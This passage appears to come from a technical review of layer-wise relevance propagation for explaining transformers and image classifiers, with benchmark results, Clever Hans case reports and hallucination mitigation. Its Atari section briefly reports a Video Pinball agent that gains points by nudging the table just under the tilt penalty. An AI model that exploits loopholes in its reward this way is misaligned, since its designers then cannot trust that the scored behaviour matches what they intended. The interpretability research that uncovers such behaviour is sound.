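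To find out where the softmax rule causes disagreement, You and colleagues started from AttnLRP and skipped the rule in selected layers, sending all relevance to the values there. On SST, skipping it in layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. Skipping it in layers 7 to 12 gave 0.55, slightly better than skipping it in every layer, while skipping it in layers 1 to 6 gave 0.29. They conclude that the rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

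The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Skipping the rule in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best value, 0.30, came from skipping it in the first seven to nine layers. So the layers where the rule helps depend on the task, even for the same type of model.

An image experiment also supports keeping relevance away from the attention weights. *Playing the Network Backward* adapted LRP-alpha-beta to the image transformer ViT-B/16 by holding the attention weights constant. Its best version located objects better than every other method tested, including rules designed for transformers. When the ordinary gradient replaced the rule inside the attention blocks, the localisation score fell from 0.711 to 0.624. The experimenters had chosen the other settings for good localisation with constant weights, which may have widened the gap.

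### Patching internal components

A user may want to know which parts of a model produced an answer, rather than which words in the prompt. Relevance passes through every component on its way to the input, so LRP yields a score for each attention head and each MLP as well. Activation patching can test these scores. It runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the activation of one component with its activation on a second prompt, and records how much the output changes:

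$$c(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here n is the component, x is the original prompt, x′ is the second prompt and 𝓛 is the output of interest. This measures a causal effect inside the model, but it requires running the model once for every component.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient at the original prompt:

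$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

That takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. But the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and patching usually makes large ones.

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same formula but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient, the relevance per unit of activation. Rezaei Jafari, Nanda and colleagues developed it to avoid the noise of gradients in deep networks. In the normalisation example, the input is (1, 7), the second output is 1.4, and we replace the 7 with another number. The gradient is 0.004, and the LRP coefficient is 1/5 = 0.2.

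| Replacement for 7 | Actual change in the output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | −0.028 | −1.4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.024 | −1.2 |
| 14 | 0.01 | 0.028 | 1.4 |

RelP is exact when the replacement is zero, because its rule measures contributions relative to zero. With a replacement of 1, RelP predicts three times the actual change, and attribution patching predicts about a seventeenth of it. When the entry doubles, the gradient's prediction is much closer to the actual change. So neither coefficient is always better, and only an experiment can show which is more accurate for the changes made when patching real models.

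Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran that experiment on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). One example prompt is "After Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", and the correct continuation is "Anna". In the second prompt of each pair, the two people swap roles. The output they measured was the difference between the logits for the two names. They used 100 pairs of prompts and eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, the largest with 7 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of patching.

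RelP outperformed attribution patching across the models, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For GPT-2 Large's MLPs, the correlation was 0.006 using the gradient and 0.956 using LRP. This is stronger evidence for LRP's rules than the early deletion tests on photographs, because RelP and attribution patching differ only in the coefficient. LRP's advantage here can't come from multiplying by the input or from a comparison with squared gradients.

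The test is limited to one task with three sentence templates. Its score is a correlation, which ignores scale, so a method that overestimated every effect threefold would still score 1. A few components with very large effects can also dominate the score. In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the set of internal features that Pythia-70M uses to match verbs to their subjects. RelP's selection was about as faithful as that of integrated gradients, which takes more computation because it needs the gradient at many points.

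### The same idea in larger language models

Layer-wise target propagation (LTP) starts from the vector the model uses to compute the chosen token's logit and passes this target vector backwards through the network. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the target vector that reaches it. Jantsch and colleagues present LTP as a separate framework, but it closely resembles LRP. It keeps the normalisation divisor constant and uses AttnLRP's approach to softmax. By default, half of a head's score goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, the same shares that AttnLRP's equal splits produce.

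They tested LTP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three data sets: Known 1000 (factual statements to complete), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and IMDb (reviews). One test replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors, which should lower the probability of the correct answer. The other replaced all tokens except the highest-scoring ones, which should preserve that probability. The table gives the combined scores; higher is better.

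| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD 2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Mean attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

Gradient times input was hardly better than random on two of the data sets. Like LTP and the test, it measures contributions from a baseline of zero, so the baseline can't explain the poor result. LTP's modified treatment of products, normalisation and activation functions is a likelier reason for its better results. But Jantsch and colleagues did not include an LRP method in this comparison, so we can't tell whether LTP improves on AttnLRP. On SQuAD, simply averaging the attention weights came close to the best score.

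They also ranked attention heads and individual MLP neurons. On Known 1000, LTP scored 123.50 and attribution patching scored 81.39. On IOI, LTP scored 86.87 and attribution patching scored 84.39, but a simple ranking of attention heads by the size of their activations scored higher than both, at 92.92.

One test compared LTP's scores with the effects measured by activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads on 200 IOI examples. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was 0.39 over all heads but 0.905 among the heads that had an effect. About 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was largely noise. On the longer SQuAD prompts, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

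LTP's scores do not add up to the logit. Jantsch and colleagues measured the gap between the total score and the target logit and found 0.73 for LTP, 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the gradient. Gradient times input would have a gap of about 1 if its scores nearly cancelled, as they do in normalisation. LTP comes closer and ranks tokens well, but its scores are still far from a complete decomposition of the output.

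The best split of the score also depended on what was being explained. LTP explained tokens best with 50% to 70% of the score on the paths that carry content, such as the values. It explained internal components best with only about 20% on those paths and the rest on the queries, keys and gates. CP-LRP sends all of an attention head's score through the values, which suits tokens better than internal components. A single rule for products is therefore unlikely to be best for both.

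### Learning which components matter

Methods that pass scores backwards have to estimate what patching would do. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a ranking of components for each task. Each training step picks a random number k and softly keeps the k highest-ranked components, while moving the others towards their activations on a second prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the components' scores so that the model still gives its original answer. Because k varies, training produces a single ranking in which each smaller set of components lies inside the larger ones.

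Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and model. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, patches the rest from the second prompt, and measures how much of the original preference for the correct answer remains. Matryoshka attribution significantly outperformed all the other methods they tested, including AttnLRP, integrated gradients and patching one component at a time.

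AttnLRP is thus a weaker baseline here, but Matryoshka attribution trains on nearly the same operation that the benchmark measures. It also needs many passes through the model, whereas AttnLRP needs one backward pass per example. Its learned ranking applies to a whole task, so it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, as LRP was designed to do.

Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark's main score has no upper limit and that large sets of components dominate it. They added a second score that rewards small sets, and on that score integrated gradients sometimes slightly outperformed their method.

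The comparison of the rankings supports the RelP results. Weak gradient methods ranked the attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked the MLPs differently. AttnLRP's rankings were close to those of the stronger methods, including actual patching. RelP's largest improvement over the gradient was also on MLP outputs, so two different benchmarks suggest that the ordinary gradient is least reliable for MLPs and that LRP's rules help most there.

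### From scores to graphs

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) traces how information moves between components within a single layer, which a score for each component doesn't show. It applies integrated gradients separately to the attention part and the MLP to measure how much each token contributed to the change in another token's vector, then multiplies the two parts' contributions along each path. The contributions at each step add up to 1, so the combined contributions do too, much as LRP preserves total relevance.

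Suzuki and colleagues tested on BERT-base whether the combined contributions match those from applying integrated gradients to the layer as a whole. The choice of baseline for attention mattered most, and one of the best choices was the vector of the token being explained. With that choice, the token doesn't differ from its own baseline, so its contribution to itself is zero and they have to estimate it with a separate formula. Agreement between two versions of the same method is also weaker evidence than agreement with an intervention, and they don't compare their results with LRP's.

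*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AttnLRP to build graphs that span the whole model. Each node is the vector of one token at one layer, and each edge shows how much relevance passed between two nodes. The graphs explain the difference between the logit of a wrong token that the model produced and the logit of a token that would have been correct. Adding a constant to every logit would change the total relevance of a single logit, but it does not change this difference.

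Building such a graph naively takes a separate backward pass for every node, and some of the prompts had more than 12,000 tokens. Tan and colleagues therefore process many nodes in one pass and omit nodes and edges with little relevance. They examined errors by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks that use tools.

A suitable pair of tokens was hard to find. Four language models proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the tokens that at least two models had proposed. The replacement token had to put the answer back on a correct course, and the model had to prefer the wrong token by a clear margin.

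| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share with a suitable pair |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2, long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH, mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus, programming | 270 | 19.6% |

About 196 of the 926 failures, or 21%, met these conditions. Tan and colleagues found the explanations informative for some of the failures they analysed, but not all. Their strict selection makes the comparisons cleaner, but it leaves out errors that have no single starting point or that changing one token would not have corrected.

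## Case reports from the use of relevance maps

Developers also use relevance maps to look for faults that nobody has thought to test for. In the best-known case, an image classifier recognised many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The group that developed LRP first reported this in 2016. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes it again, along with several later cases. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

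### The copyright tag

The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design than a deep network. It describes many small patches of an image, summarises them in one long list of numbers, and applies a linear classifier to the list. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained it on Pascal VOC and compared it with a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, which measures how well a model ranks images with horses above the rest. The Fisher vector model scored 80.5% and the network 81.6%, so the test results gave no reason for suspicion.

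The relevance maps for the Fisher vector model used LRP-0 in the linear classifier, LRP-epsilon in the summarising step, and the flat rule to spread each patch's relevance over its pixels. For some horse photographs, most of the relevance was in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the data set as a benchmark.

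Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the model no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The same edit hardly changed the neural network's output. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified it as a horse. The meadow may have helped, but the model did not classify the same picture as a horse without the tag. Over the whole test set, the model recognised a much larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones.

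The conclusion doesn't depend on trusting LRP, because the heatmap only suggested a hypothesis, which the edits then tested. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence for LRP over sensitivity analysis. The paper compares LRP with gradient maps on game-playing networks, not on this classifier. A model that reacts so strongly to a tag may well have a steep gradient there, and covering parts of the image one at a time would probably have revealed the tag's influence too.

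### Clustering many heatmaps

Someone had to look at individual heatmaps to find the tag, which is impractical for a large data set. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each. It shrinks every heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid and links each one to its most similar neighbours. If W contains the strengths of these links and D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's total link strength, the groups can be read from the eigenvalues of

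$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four heatmaps form two separate pairs with links of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The large gap after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. SpRAy searches for such gaps in the eigenvalues of a normalised version of L.

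SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse photographs. One contained horses with riders, one contained hurdles and other parts of a riding contest, and two contained the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The neural network's heatmaps for the same photographs formed a single group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group, so clustering them without the heatmaps would have missed the tag.

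SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the neural network. The network needs square images, so the developers had filled the space beside or above and below each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. For aeroplanes in the sky, this produced plain blue bands, and in one group of heatmaps most of the relevance was on these bands. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the effect of these bands by filling the space in other ways, all of which lowered the average aeroplane score for aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered it most, and a sky-blue fill lowered it much less than a random colour. A plain fill also raised the aeroplane score for photographs of other things, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides.

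The same researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and overlooked the bands. Such misses are rarely documented, and we know about this one only because a later analysis found the bands. Case reports can establish that a method found a real flaw, but we can't use them to determine how many flaws it misses, because undiscovered flaws go unreported.

### Relevance outside the object

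A simpler way to summarise many heatmaps is to compare the relevance inside and outside the boxes that people have drawn around the objects. Lapuschkin and colleagues use the ratio

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes}}{\text{mean positive relevance per pixel inside the boxes}}$$

where both means include only pixels with positive relevance. A high ratio suggests that the model relies on context. The Fisher vector model had higher ratios than the neural network for most classes, and the highest for boats and aeroplanes. Its boat heatmaps marked the water, and boats that hid the water often received negative relevance. When Lapuschkin and colleagues showed it a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane".

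The ratio divides the average relevance of positive pixels outside the box by the average inside it, so it can be low even when most of the positive relevance lies outside. Suppose the box contains 100 positive pixels with an average relevance of 3, and the background contains 900 with an average of 1. The ratio is only 1/3, although 75% of the positive relevance is outside the box. The comparison between the two models is also imperfect, because the flat rule blurs the Fisher vector heatmaps and can push relevance across the edge of a box.

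For the neural network, Samek and colleagues report that context mattered for chairs and sofas but apparently not for aeroplanes. Furniture often appears together in these photographs, so some of the context for a chair is a table that the network has also learned to recognise. The low ratio for aeroplanes is more troubling, because SpRAy later found the blue bands in that class. The network did not depend mainly on the bands, and averaging over all the aeroplane photographs hid the ones where they mattered.

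Readers can also trust a heatmap too much when it marks the object. Samek and colleagues compare two networks on animal photographs and find that GoogLeNet's relevance is more concentrated on the animal's face than CaffeNet's. They suggest that GoogLeNet focuses better on the relevant information. This is plausible, but their evidence is the heatmaps themselves, and the two architectures may spread relevance differently. Covering the faces would test the suggestion more directly.

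Checks in medicine can have a similar gap. In their Alzheimer's study, discussed earlier, Eitel and Ritter retrained the network ten times and found that LRP heatmaps were comparatively repeatable. If all the patients' scans had contained a mark from one scanner, all ten networks could have learned to use it, and their heatmaps would have agreed. Retraining on the same data can't expose such a flaw, but editing the scans or testing on scans from another hospital could.

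### Agents that play Atari games

The 2019 paper's clearest comparison with sensitivity analysis comes from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball with a paddle against a wall of bricks. The network receives the last four frames of the screen and estimates the long-term reward of each action. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the estimate for the best action using the z-plus rule, with the squared-weight rule in the lowest layers.

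They trained six networks and saved each one at 200 points during training. All the saved networks then received the same recorded frames, so that differences between heatmaps reflected the networks and not the course of the game. For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, meaning the cleared bricks at the sides of the wall, they calculated

$$r = \frac{R_{\text{obj}} / A_{\text{obj}}}{R_{\text{all}} / A_{\text{all}}}$$

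where R is the summed relevance and A the number of pixels, either for the object or for the whole frame. A value of 1 means that the object receives no more relevance than its size would suggest. Relevance concentrated on the ball first, even before the networks could play well, and on the paddle a little later. After roughly 40 to 50 of the 200 training stages, it began to shift to the tunnel. A ball that gets through the tunnel bounces around above the wall and scores quickly. The agents did learn to dig tunnels, so their behaviour confirms what the heatmaps suggested. A smaller network never shifted its relevance to the tunnel, and it played worse than people do.

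The gradient maps of the same six networks did not show this change. They highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, and did not highlight the tunnel at all. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that the gradient marks where the ball's presence would most change the expected reward. Gradient and relevance maps differed in the same way over the empty street in the scooter photograph, and this difference doesn't mean that the gradients were wrong.

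LRP's success here also depended on the rule used in the lowest layers. The cleared bricks leave black pixels, and because their value is zero, z-plus or gradient times input would have given them no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues chose the squared-weight rule because it can. The case therefore favours this combination of rules over sensitivity analysis, but a different LRP rule could also have missed the tunnel.

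In Video Pinball, the heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, the levers that normally keep the ball in play. Recordings showed that the agent instead steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it. It passed the ball through one target four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another target and scored there repeatedly. A patient observer could have noticed the nudging without a heatmap, but Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that it would have taken many more games to conclude that the agent was ignoring the flippers.

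### Changing relevance to reduce hallucinations

A more recent use changes the relevance while the model is running. Multimodal language models answer questions about images or sounds, and they sometimes describe things that aren't there. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, suspect that such models rely too much on the text and too little on the image or sound. Their method, LIME (unrelated to the older explanation method of that name), uses AttnLRP to calculate the relevance of every input token to the next word. It then adjusts the attention keys and values by a small amount Δ that minimises

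$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}(\Delta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\Delta)$$

The first term falls when relevance moves from the text to the image or sound tokens. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes changes from the original next-word probabilities. After each word, LIME discards the adjustment and starts again, so the model's weights never change.

One benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a photograph. LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%, slightly above the best competing method at 87.0%. For a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gain was only about one percentage point. When LLaVA described whole photographs, LIME reduced the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object from 52% to 42.7%. LLaVA also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present (72% instead of 75.2%), so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer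 objects overall.

To test whether the shift in relevance caused the improvement, Allouche and Keshet changed which tokens the optimisation targeted and kept everything else the same:

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| Raised for random tokens | 83.35% |
| Raised for all image tokens (LIME) | 90.44% |
| Raised for the object's own tokens | 92.12% |
| Lowered for all image tokens | 82.65% |
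| Lowered for the object's own tokens | 79.82% |

This is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters, since changing random ones had almost no effect. But the correct answer to every question in this test was "yes", so the errors were missed objects, not hallucinations. A change that only made the model answer "yes" more often would also have scored well. The first benchmark makes that explanation less likely, because accuracy also rose there, and some of its questions were about absent objects.

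The experiment doesn't show that LRP is necessary, because Allouche and Keshet did not try the same optimisation with gradients. LIME also made LLaVA 9.4 times slower than normal with seven optimisation steps per word, and 6.7 times slower with five. With five steps, LLaVA reached 88.8% on one part of the benchmark, where a competing method, MemVR, reached 88.5% with almost no slowdown.

### Using relevance to estimate sensitivity

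Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, use LRP for a question about sensitivity. They train a transformer to forecast several variables from their past values, and want to know which past values directly cause which later ones. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the answer can be read from a quantity called gradient energy. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the gradient energy for variable j, at a delay of ℓ steps, and variable i is

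$$G_{j,i}^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right]$$

where f_i is the best forecast of variable i. This is squared sensitivity averaged over the data. If it is above zero, j is a direct cause of i at that delay, and otherwise it is not. In practice, however, Wang and colleagues replace it with the average absolute relevance from AttnLRP, 𝔼[|R|]. They argue that LRP is less noisy than the raw gradient and accounts for both the attention and MLP parts of the network.

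The substitution is reasonable because applying the theorem only requires distinguishing zero from nonzero. In a linear model, a variable's relevance is its weight times its value, so both averages are zero if the weight is zero and positive otherwise, provided the variable isn't always zero. Averaging also removes the usual difficulty with absent features, since a variable that is zero at one moment will have other values later. For a transformer, the match is only approximate because AttnLRP modifies the gradient in attention and normalisation.

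The two measures can still rank causes differently. In the model f = 2x₁ + x₂, the gradient energies are 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. If x₁ has an average size of 1 and x₂ an average size of 5, the average relevances are 2 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. The ranking matters because Wang and colleagues keep only the k highest-scoring causes of each variable, since estimates from real data are rarely exactly zero. With k = 1, they would select x₁ by gradient energy but x₂ by relevance. Putting the variables on the same scale would remove the disagreement in this example.

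They tested the method on simulated data with known causes. It was generally at least as accurate as specialised methods, especially with many variables or long delays, though simpler methods needed less data when the relationships were linear. Raw attention weights worked well for one-layer transformers but revealed little about the causes in deeper ones. That comparison supports LRP over attention weights, but testing whether LRP also improves on the gradient would require comparing it with the gradient energy it replaces.

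Even a perfect estimate of the transformer's sensitivities would identify causes only if the theorem's assumptions held. The theorem assumes that there are no effects within a single time step and no hidden variables that create misleading correlations. When Wang and colleagues added hidden variables to the simulations, the transformer learned false links, and its accuracy fell as the number of hidden variables grew. They could correct many of these errors by passing the results to a causal discovery method designed for hidden variables.
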